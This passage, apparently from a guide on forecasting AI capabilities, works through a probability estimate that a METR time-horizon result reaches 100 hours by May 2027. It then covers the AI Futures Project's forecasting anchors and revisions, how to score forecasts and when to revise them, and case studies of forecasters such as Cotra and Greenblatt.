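Errors in a growth forecast multiply, so they are easiest to express in doublings. METR's interval for the growth rate covers 1.22 to 2.86 doublings in six months. If it is a 95% interval, it spans about 3.9 standard deviations, so the growth rate contributes an error of about 0.42 doublings. The starting level could be a third too high or too low, which contributes another 0.4. The next record-holder will also have its own measurement error. METR's January interval for Claude Opus 4.5 implied an error of 0.54 doublings. If these errors are independent, the total is √(0.42² + 0.4² + 0.54²), or about 0.8 doublings.

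The 100-hour threshold is 1.32 doublings above 40 hours, which puts it 0.34 doublings, or 0.43 standard deviations, below the central estimate. A normal distribution has 67% of its probability above that point.

The measurement error could easily be larger. If METR's new suite measures a 100-hour model no better than the old one measured Claude Opus 4.6, the spread rises to 1.1 doublings and the chance falls to 62%.

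### Capability and publication

The 67% is the chance that the best model that developers have ready would score at least 100 hours. Its developer also has to release it, and METR has to test it and publish a usable figure. A forecaster might give these three steps probabilities of 95%, 85% and 87%, which multiply to about 70%. The forecast is then 67% × 70%, or about 47%.

All three figures are guesses, and METR's recent record suggests they may be generous. After adding Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, METR added nothing until 20 November, 196 days later. The deadline is only 192 days after 20 November. METR presumably spent some of the earlier gap building the new suite, so the next gap should be shorter, but METR warns that it may skip releases entirely.

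The 70% has to be the chance of publication given that the model is good enough. That may be lower than the chance for an average model, because developers are most likely to hold back strong models for safety reasons.

The 53% probability of a no has two separate parts: 33 points for models falling short and 20 for a good enough model without a published figure. If the answer is no, there is still a 38% chance that the capability existed. A company planning for what agents will be able to do should use the 67% chance that a good enough model exists, while someone betting on METR's chart should use the 47% chance of a yes.

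### Which assumption matters most

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others as they were.

| Assumption | Used above | Less favourable | More favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, ends of METR's interval | 3.6 months | 4.9 months: 32% | 2.1 months: 68% |
| Doubling time, METR's January estimates | 3.6 months | 131 days: 38% | 89 days: 57% |
| Chance of publication | 70% | 50%: 33% | 90%: 60% |
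| Starting level | 40 hours | 30 hours: 33% | 50 hours: 56% |
| Time for progress | 6 months | 5.3 months: 40% | 7.9 months: 60% |
| Spread, in doublings | 0.8 | 1.1: 44% | 0.5: 53% |

The forecast is most sensitive to the doubling time if any value in METR's interval is allowed. But values near the ends of that interval are unlikely, and switching between METR's two January estimates changes the forecast by only about 20 percentage points. Raising the chance of publication from 50% to 90% changes it by 27. An hour spent finding out what METR plans to test could therefore be more useful than an hour spent refining the trend.

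The forecast also depends on how many models METR tests, because only one estimate has to reach 100 hours. With two equally capable models and independent measurement errors, the chance that at least one estimate does so is 81% instead of 67%, which would raise the forecast to 57%. That increase is too large, because METR's trend line runs through past record-holders and so already includes some of the measurement error that favored them.

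### The 200-hour limit

The longest tasks in METR's new suite take a person an estimated 200 hours. If success falls with task length as slowly as it did for Claude Opus 4.5, a model with a 100-hour horizon would pass about 40% of them. So the suite can probably distinguish such a model from a weaker one, if it has enough tasks of that length.

A model that far exceeds the question's threshold may not get a usable figure. The same calculation gives a 21% chance of a horizon above 200 hours, where METR has no tasks long enough to limit the estimate from above. METR might then publish only a lower bound, or endorse no figure, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the chance of a usable figure stays at 70% for horizons between 100 and 200 hours but drops to 30% beyond that, the forecast falls from 47% to 38%.

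Very fast progress could thus lead the question to resolve as no. Counting a published lower bound of 100 hours or more as a yes would remove most of this problem.

### Counting each piece of evidence once

METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast, but METR's doubling time of 3.6 months already reflects most of that speed-up, because it comes partly from models released while the speed-up was under way. Halving the doubling time to 1.8 months would raise the central estimate to about 400 hours and the forecast to 70%, but it would count most of the speed-up twice.

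The trend omits the unreleased models. Zvi notes that they raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9, or by 12%. If horizons also grew 12% faster than METR's trend, the forecast would be 53%. Because Anthropic is only one developer, half that adjustment seems more reasonable, which gives 50%.

A possible slowdown lowers the forecast. *METR Time Horizons* expected the old seven-month doubling time to return in 2026 or 2027. If it returned immediately, the forecast would be 20%. Giving that a one-in-ten chance lowers the overall forecast from 50% back to 47%. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months. However, METR's view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it has no confidence in this conclusion.

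Some evidence only appears to be independent. Naam repeats Todd's estimate that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd converted that figure from Anthropic's capability index, and the usual conversion comes from METR's own horizons. The forecaster shouldn't treat the estimate as separate confirmation of the starting level or narrow the spread because of it.

OpenAI's success rates on delegated research tasks are new data because they come from work METR did not test. They should count heavily in a forecast of what agents will do at a company, but only a little in a forecast of METR's chart, since METR measures its own tasks directly.

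Expert forecasts need the most care because several can rest on the same evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts to 2027 for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers, and named METR's Anthropic report as the biggest single reason. Zvi writes that many other people shortened their timelines because of it. A forecaster who adjusts for the report, then for these revised forecasts, and then for a panel whose members have read both has counted the report three times.

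Asking experts for separate estimates of capability and publication makes it easier to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a panel's typical answer is 60%, based on 75% for capability and 80% for publication. If the panelists think publication is likely because a developer has announced a March release, and this is news to the forecaster, the forecaster might raise their own publication estimate from 70% to 75%, bringing their overall forecast to 50%. If the panelists think the capability is likely because of METR's report, which the forecaster has already used, the forecaster should change nothing.

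Practitioners' reports count when they concern a model that METR has not tested. Suppose that in January several developers say a new model finishes week-long jobs that its predecessor failed. The forecaster judges such reports twice as likely if the next horizon will exceed 100 hours than if it will not. The odds on capability then double from 2:1 to 4:1, or 80%, and the forecast becomes 56%. Counting ten reports from launch week as independent would double the odds ten times, to 2,048:1. But the developers are reacting to the same model and reading one another's posts, so one doubling for the whole launch is closer to the truth.

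### The AI Futures Project's three anchors

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, combines evidence in a more elaborate way. It mainly forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's model simulates the growth of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It is hard to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and the model now includes three ways to set that level.

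The oldest anchor for a dated forecast is METR's time horizon, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by more than six months.

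*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two anchors that the group added in August, one of which is coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. A simple version of the method thus gives May 2028.

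The forecast's inputs are weak. In Anthropic's employee surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is a median from a group selected for heavy use of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo discounted both the level of uplift and its growth rate. If he had used the surveyed uplift of 4 and the group's corrected doubling time of 3.5 months, his forecast would have been about May 2027, a year earlier.

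A reader of the August post made the more basic objection that a speed-up multiplies what human programmers do, so even a very large one doesn't prove that AI can work without them. The full model partly addresses this by deriving uplift from the share of coding tasks that AI can do, which eventually reaches 100%. The simple extrapolation assumes that a 20-fold speed-up is enough.

The third anchor is the leading developer's annualised revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. The group extends that relation and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. The group expects a slowdown, so it assumes current growth of five to seven times a year instead of Anthropic's recent tenfold.

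Each author chose weights for the three anchors, and the model uses them to average the results. For example, if the weights were 50%, 30% and 20%, and the anchors gave chances of 40%, 30% and 20% for a certain date, the combined chance would be 33%. The group gives uplift the most weight because it has the clearest threshold for an Automated Coder, and because uplift minus 1 should grow closer to exponentially than the time horizon. The group considers the time horizon easier to measure than uplift and a more direct measure of coding ability than revenue.

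All three anchors gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. He called the methods independent, but he chose the parameters for all of them, and they share one simulation of future computing power and research. The group also admits it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift parameters.

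Even with the anchors, the authors' forecasts differed. After they adjusted the model's output by judgement, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland added time for unknown flaws in the model and for shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

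### Simple averages and elaborate models

Averaging a few simple forecasts works well when their errors differ. If three estimates are each typically off by one doubling and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by 0.58 doublings. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by 0.82. Equal weights are hard to beat when only a handful of past forecasts have resolved, because weights fitted to so few results would mostly reflect luck.

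Mistakes are harder to find in complex models. Until August, the AI Futures Project's code treated the present rate of progress as if humans alone had produced it. This would have made predicted dates too early as AI began to contribute, and hardly any reader could have noticed. The group's previous model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone, but Lifland distrusted that date and chose 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. A simpler model is easier to check, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that one of its researchers has published a simplified version of the group's current model.

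The model also failed a test in November. The group interpreted METR's report as showing that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the AI that replaces researchers. When they also required a speed-up factor of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. Because so few simulations matched, these forecasts depend heavily on unlikely parameter values and on METR's estimate being right.

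But simple averages also require choices. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared AI 2027's numerical predictions with what happened. Averaged by category, progress was 58% to 66% as fast as predicted. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. These figures were higher because categories with many predictions counted for more. Under the group's formula, 58% puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028, and 84% puts it about a year earlier. An average can also preserve an outdated input that a forecaster should have discarded, such as METR's old seven-month doubling time.

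The best argument for an elaborate model is that the pace may change as AI does more of the research. If the time horizon starts out doubling every 3.6 months and that pace rises by 20% every six months, the horizon will be only about 12% longer after six months than it would be at a constant pace, but more than three times as long after 18 months. A model with feedback can also show what would happen if developers had less computing power, which an average of trend lines cannot. For the May 2027 question, the simple calculation and a few explicit adjustments are enough. For a forecast 18 months ahead, the forecaster should run at least one version in which the pace changes, and widen the range if the result is far from that of the simple calculation.

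## Revising and scoring forecasts

The 47% forecast for METR's chart depends on a starting level of 40 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months and a guess about what METR will publish. New evidence could change any of these before 31 May 2027. The forecaster therefore needs rules for when to revisit the forecast and how far to move it, and a way to score it once the question closes.

### A review routine

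It is best to set these rules on the day of the first forecast, before a launch creates any temptation to react. For the METR question, they could be:

| Part of the routine | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fixed review | First Monday of each month, and every Monday from April |
| Early review | Within three days of a new or corrected METR figure, a public model at least five points above the Epoch record, or a delayed or cancelled frontier release |
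| Expiry | 28 February 2027, unless the forecaster renews the forecast |
| Log | Old probability, new probability, cause, and what would reverse the change |

A trigger for every new record would lead to many reviews over gains of a point or two.

The expiry date is earlier than the question's deadline because people keep quoting forecasts long after the evidence has changed. By the end of February the frontier should have advanced by about 0.8 doublings, as much as the forecast's whole spread, so a forecast that still starts from November's level leaves out a lot of evidence. An expired forecast stays on record and still counts towards the forecaster's score, so that forecasters can't avoid being scored on their worst forecasts by letting them expire.

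Forecasters should classify the causes of each change in the log as new data, corrected data, a new edition of the test, a new method, a change in the question, or the passage of time. The last is easy to overlook. Suppose the forecaster put the chance that METR would publish a usable figure within six months at 70%, and by the end of February, three months later, METR has published nothing. If the weekly chance was constant, the chance for the remaining three months is 1 − √0.3, or 45%. The passage of time alone should then lower the forecast from 47% (67% × 70%) to 30% (67% × 45%).

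### Scoring a yes/no forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The log score, in the form used here, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69.

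| Probability of yes | Brier, if yes | Brier, if no | Log, if yes | Log, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying so (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Saying 90% to look decisive, or 50% to look cautious, worsens the expected score to 0.25.

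The Brier and log scores differ mainly in how they treat false certainty. If the answer is no, a forecaster who said 99% does only slightly worse than one who said 95% on the Brier score, but much worse on the log score. A forecast of 100% that fails has an infinite log score. The log score therefore suits forecasts of dangerous capabilities, where someone may drop a safeguard because a forecaster called an event impossible. With only a few questions, the Brier score is easier to use because it caps how much one bad miss can affect the average.

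A forecast that has been revised can be scored in several ways. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 47% chance for four months, then an 80% chance for two months, and the event happens. The first forecast has a Brier score of 0.28 and the last has 0.04. The average over the six months is 0.20. This average is the fairest measure of the forecaster's overall performance, because scoring only the last forecast rewards people for waiting until the answer is obvious. The first forecast is also worth scoring separately if someone based a budget or a plan on it.

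### Scoring a range

Quantile loss scores a forecast given as percentiles. For a median, the loss is half the distance between the forecast and the result. For an 80th percentile, it is 0.8 times the distance if the result is higher and 0.2 times if it is lower. A result above the 80th percentile should be rare, so the rule penalises it more. For a 20th percentile, the two weights swap.

Errors in time-horizon forecasts should be measured in doublings. If the result is 40 hours, a forecast of 20 hours is then as wrong as a forecast of 80. Measured in hours, the error of the 80-hour forecast would be twice as large.

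### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra recounts her 14 January 2026 forecast of the best 50% time horizon at the end of that year. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at about five hours. Extending the 2019–2025 trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours. She thought the pace might have picked up recently, so she set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40.

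By 5 March Cotra considered this forecast much too low. METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but the interval was very wide, so she looked at the individual tasks instead of taking the figure literally. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Elsewhere, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and converted a large game to run on another system, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, though she doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure it.

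Her revision combined a higher starting point with a faster pace. Going from five hours to 24 by the end of December required horizons to double about every 5.8 months. At that pace, starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours would have given about 43 hours. Reaching 100 hours required a doubling every 3.5 months. The faster pace therefore accounted for more than half of the revision, measured in doublings.

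These scores are provisional because they rely on a second-hand report that METR's November figure was about 40 hours. If that is right, Cotra's January median has a loss of 0.37 doublings, and the March guess, treated as a median of exactly 100 hours, has a loss of 0.66. The old trend, at 20 hours, would have had a loss of 0.50, so her upward adjustment in January helped. Her January 80th percentile matched the reported figure, so its loss is zero, and her 20th percentile has a loss of 0.28.

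This verdict could easily change, because the forecasts were for the end of December and the 40-hour figure seems to be for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. At METR's latest doubling time, the frontier would rise from 40 hours at that release to about 85 by the end of the year.

| Result | Loss, January median (24 hours) | Loss, March guess (100 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 0.37 | 0.66 |
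| 49 hours | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 85 hours | 0.91 | 0.12 |

An error of less than a quarter in the 40-hour figure could reverse the ranking. The tasks have also changed, and Newsroom America describes those added in November as longer and more open-ended. METR's previous change of task suite moved individual models' horizons by more than a quarter. Scoring should therefore wait until METR has tested the models that were public at the end of December, and even then it will compare forecasts about one suite with results from another.

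The size of the revision is informative whatever the result. If Cotra's January uncertainty followed a normal distribution in doublings, she gave a horizon above 100 hours only about a 1% chance. Seven weeks later she thought it more likely than not. New evidence can justify such a large change, but this should happen very rarely, so the January range was probably too narrow or the March guess went too far.

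Cotra also questions whether time horizons will remain meaningful for tasks longer than a few weeks. One person has to keep a whole one-hour debugging task in mind, but a team can divide a year-long software project into many smaller tasks. If AI agents can divide and hand over work in the same way, those that succeed on 80-hour tasks might be able to continue almost indefinitely. Measured horizons would then rise sharply after a modest gain in ability. One of her colleagues suggested instead measuring the calendar time a large team would need. A forecaster who revises a forecast for this reason should log the revision as a change in what the test measures.

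A log that records only probabilities can miss changes of mind. In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research without people by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, but by March, after Opus 4.6, she again thought 10% was about right.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project published its current forecasting model on 31 December 2025 and planned to update its forecasts quarterly. The table gives two of its forecasters' medians for the Automated Coder, the model's coding milestone. The November forecasts are instead for the superhuman AI researcher, which could replace a company's human researchers.

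| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Starting point |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New data, and a lower bar for the milestone |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods, with some new data |
| November 2026 | Researcher likely in 2027 | Researcher likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

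In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues said that agentic coding had progressed faster than they expected. They cited METR's trend and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Kokotajlo moved his forecast earlier, and about six months of that shift, roughly a third, came from the shorter time horizon he set for an Automated Coder rather than from new data.

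The two causes overlap because Claude Opus 4.6 both extended the trend and persuaded him to lower the requirement. Letting one model affect the forecast twice can be reasonable, since a model can be both more capable than expected and more useful at its level of capability. But forecasters should log the two effects separately, so that they can restore the old requirement if the model later proves less useful than it seemed.

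The August revision is harder to divide. Besides adding two anchors and correcting its code, the AI Futures Project began to simulate the training of the leading model, which reduced its estimated chance of very rapid progress after the Automated Coder. Lifland also raised his estimate of how fast AI models' research taste (the ability to choose promising experiments) improves, based on early results from P-Zero Research, which tests models for it. The project also decided that its dates would from then on assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the forecasters had already assumed this, but any who hadn't were now answering a different question.

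Running each combination of model and data can separate these effects. If the old model gives June 2029 with old data and January 2029 with new data, and the new model gives March 2028 with new data, then the data account for five months of the change and the model for ten. Doing the calculation in the other order is also worthwhile, because new data can have a different effect in the new model.

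The next update, by Lifland and colleagues, appeared five days after METR's report on Anthropic. Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the others, had previously given a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. In the update, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

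This change came mainly from data. The group kept its model, even though METR's result was very unlikely under it, and compared it with several simpler methods. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending the level of automation that Anthropic reports for its own research gave late 2027, and extending workers' own estimates of uplift gave mid-2028. These methods are easier to check than the full model, but they rely heavily on information about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

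The revision also depends on METR's central estimate. The group's figure of 1.7 times for the AI-driven speed-up matches 2^0.8, where 2 is METR's estimate of how many times faster the pace has become and 0.8 is AI's share. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's plausible range and 2.4 at the top, and 1.2 would have been much less surprising. As Infobae notes, METR warns that its index uses easily checked tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement. The group called its search for flaws in its model highly preliminary, so some of the November change may belong under "new method" once that search is finished.

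### Grading *AI 2027*

Forecasters can check a detailed scenario against the pace of events long before its final outcome. If a quantity takes 16 months to reach a level that *AI 2027* has it reaching in 12, events are moving at 75% of the scenario's pace. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, and by April the group was using an overall pace of roughly 65%, which implied an Automated Coder in 2028. In August it put the pace at 70% to 90% and used 75%, which implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027. As a result, Kokotajlo shifted his forecast earlier by one month.

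Progress may have sped up between the two gradings, but the group had also changed what it graded. It dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power, omitted one about the leading Chinese company's computing power for lack of data, and began to estimate the uplift from public and internal models separately. Changes like these can move the average even if the pace of progress stays the same. If four quantities are progressing at 50%, 60%, 80% and 90% of the predicted pace, the average is 70%, and dropping the slowest raises it to 77%. To measure a change in pace, the group would have to grade the same list both times.

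The qualitative results were mixed. The scenario's section for early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was close to what happened. The section for the middle of the year predicted that China's government would bring its AI projects together and prioritize acquiring computing power, but the group found no sign of this. The scenario's largest numerical error was in public attention to AI. The survey used to grade that prediction showed no rise, but the group thinks AI has become much more prominent and wonders whether it chose the wrong measure.

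Whether the *AI 2027* scenario was too fast or too slow can depend on the measure. According to the August grading, real progress was behind the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds the scenario wrong by a factor of more than 100 on the length of real tasks that agents complete. A single percentage is useful for adjusting dates, but it hides these differences.

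### Ryan Greenblatt's revisions

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, revised his forecast of a gap that most time-horizon charts don't show. He had expected models' 50% horizons to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE [software engineering] tasks*, he raised his estimate to about 20 times and thought well over 100 times was plausible. The increase from four to 20 is 2.3 doublings, a larger error than either of Cotra's if 40 hours is right.

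Greenblatt concluded that AI was further along than he had thought and also more useful at a given level of capability, so he expected faster progress during the year. His revision is a good model for a log entry because it gives the old figure, the new one and the reason for the difference. He also limited the lesson to one kind of task. For randomly chosen work inside AI companies, he thought horizons were only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and he saw no sign of a rapidly growing gap. Naam later calculated a far larger gap, though at an 80% success rate.

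Greenblatt forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below the AI Futures Project's 1.7. The group also cites a private estimate of 1.7 times from Greenblatt, but that was for the productivity of research staff, and a gain in staff productivity speeds up overall progress by much less. Someone who logged both of his figures under "speed-up" would see a large revision where there may have been none.

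### Why a few questions say little about skill

Suppose two people forecast independent events that each have a 70% chance of happening. One always says 70% and the other always says 60%. On average, the better forecaster's Brier score is only 0.01 lower per question. The standard deviation of that difference on a single question is about 0.09, so it would take roughly 340 questions for the better forecaster's lead to reach twice its standard error. A ten-point gap is a substantial difference in skill, but most people who forecast AI will not have 340 questions resolved in a decade.

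Correlated questions make the comparison harder. If questions have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, even an unlimited number of them provides no more information than two independent questions. A forecaster who expected fast progress in 2026 and gave high probabilities on ten benchmarks would probably have scored well on most of them, but mainly because they were right once about the overall pace.

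A forecaster can learn more from a short record by choosing questions that depend on different things, such as a benchmark score, a company's revenue, a release date and whether an evaluator will publish. It also helps to compare each forecast's score with that of a simple trend. Beating the trend with large adjustments in both directions is stronger evidence of skill than beating it by always adding a little.

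Forecasts about distant events should include earlier checks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making such a prediction at all, but criticises its vagueness and lack of intermediate predictions. An 18-month forecast could include medians for three, six and twelve months. These would expose a wrong growth rate a year earlier, though they would not be independent tests, since the same wrong rate would throw them all off.

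### How far to move after a launch

The noisier a surprising result is, the less it should change the forecast. In the forecast for May 2027, uncertainty about the starting level and growth rate was 0.58 doublings, and measurement error was 0.54. If the next model's measured horizon is one doubling above the forecast and both errors are normally distributed, the best estimate of its true horizon rises by 0.58² / (0.58² + 0.54²), or 54% of the surprise. If the measurement error were about 0.95 doublings, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate would rise by only 27% of the surprise.

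Launch-day claims are usually even noisier. A forecaster can record a provisional revision on launch day and another after the first independent test. If, over ten launches, the second revision usually reverses part of the first, the forecaster is reacting too strongly to announcements.

Another test for overreaction is to add up the squares of all the changes in a forecast, including the final move to 0% or 100%. For a well-calibrated forecaster who starts at probability p, the total should average p(1 − p), which is about 0.25 when p is 47%. A forecast that goes from 47% to 70%, back to 45%, up to 72% and down to 50% before the question resolves has a total of 0.49, about twice as much. One such total could be bad luck, but the same result across many questions would mean that the forecaster is reacting to noise.

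Underreaction instead produces revisions that keep going in the same direction. A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make it now. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier in every update of 2026, and Cotra said in the title of her March post that she had repeated an earlier underestimate. Three revisions in the same direction are weak evidence of underreaction, because an unbiased forecaster would make them about a quarter of the time. The group is also aware of the problem and subtitled its April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

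Zvi argues that people who made major revisions after METR's report had been mistaken beforehand. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, and had since raised its figure, so METR's estimate went only modestly further. He made only minor revisions himself because he had already made the large ones. His argument is strong against people who hadn't read those documents, but weaker against those who had read them and discounted a company's claims about itself, because METR's confirmation gave them new evidence.

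### The cost of constant revision

Small corrections improve accuracy very little. If the true probability is 50%, moving from 47% to 50% improves the expected Brier score by 0.0009, while moving from 30% to 50% improves it by 0.04. Unless a decision depends on the exact figure, a forecaster can postpone changes of less than five percentage points until the next fixed review and use the time to check the large assumptions.

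Frequent revisions can also disrupt the plans of people who use the forecast. Suppose a company plans to hand its maintenance work to agents if the chance of a sufficiently good model is above 50%. If the forecast moves between 47% and 53% every week, the company could keep reversing a plan that takes months to carry out. It could instead start the plan when the forecast passes 60% and cancel it only if the forecast falls below 40%. The forecaster can then record every change in their estimate without forcing the company to act on each one.
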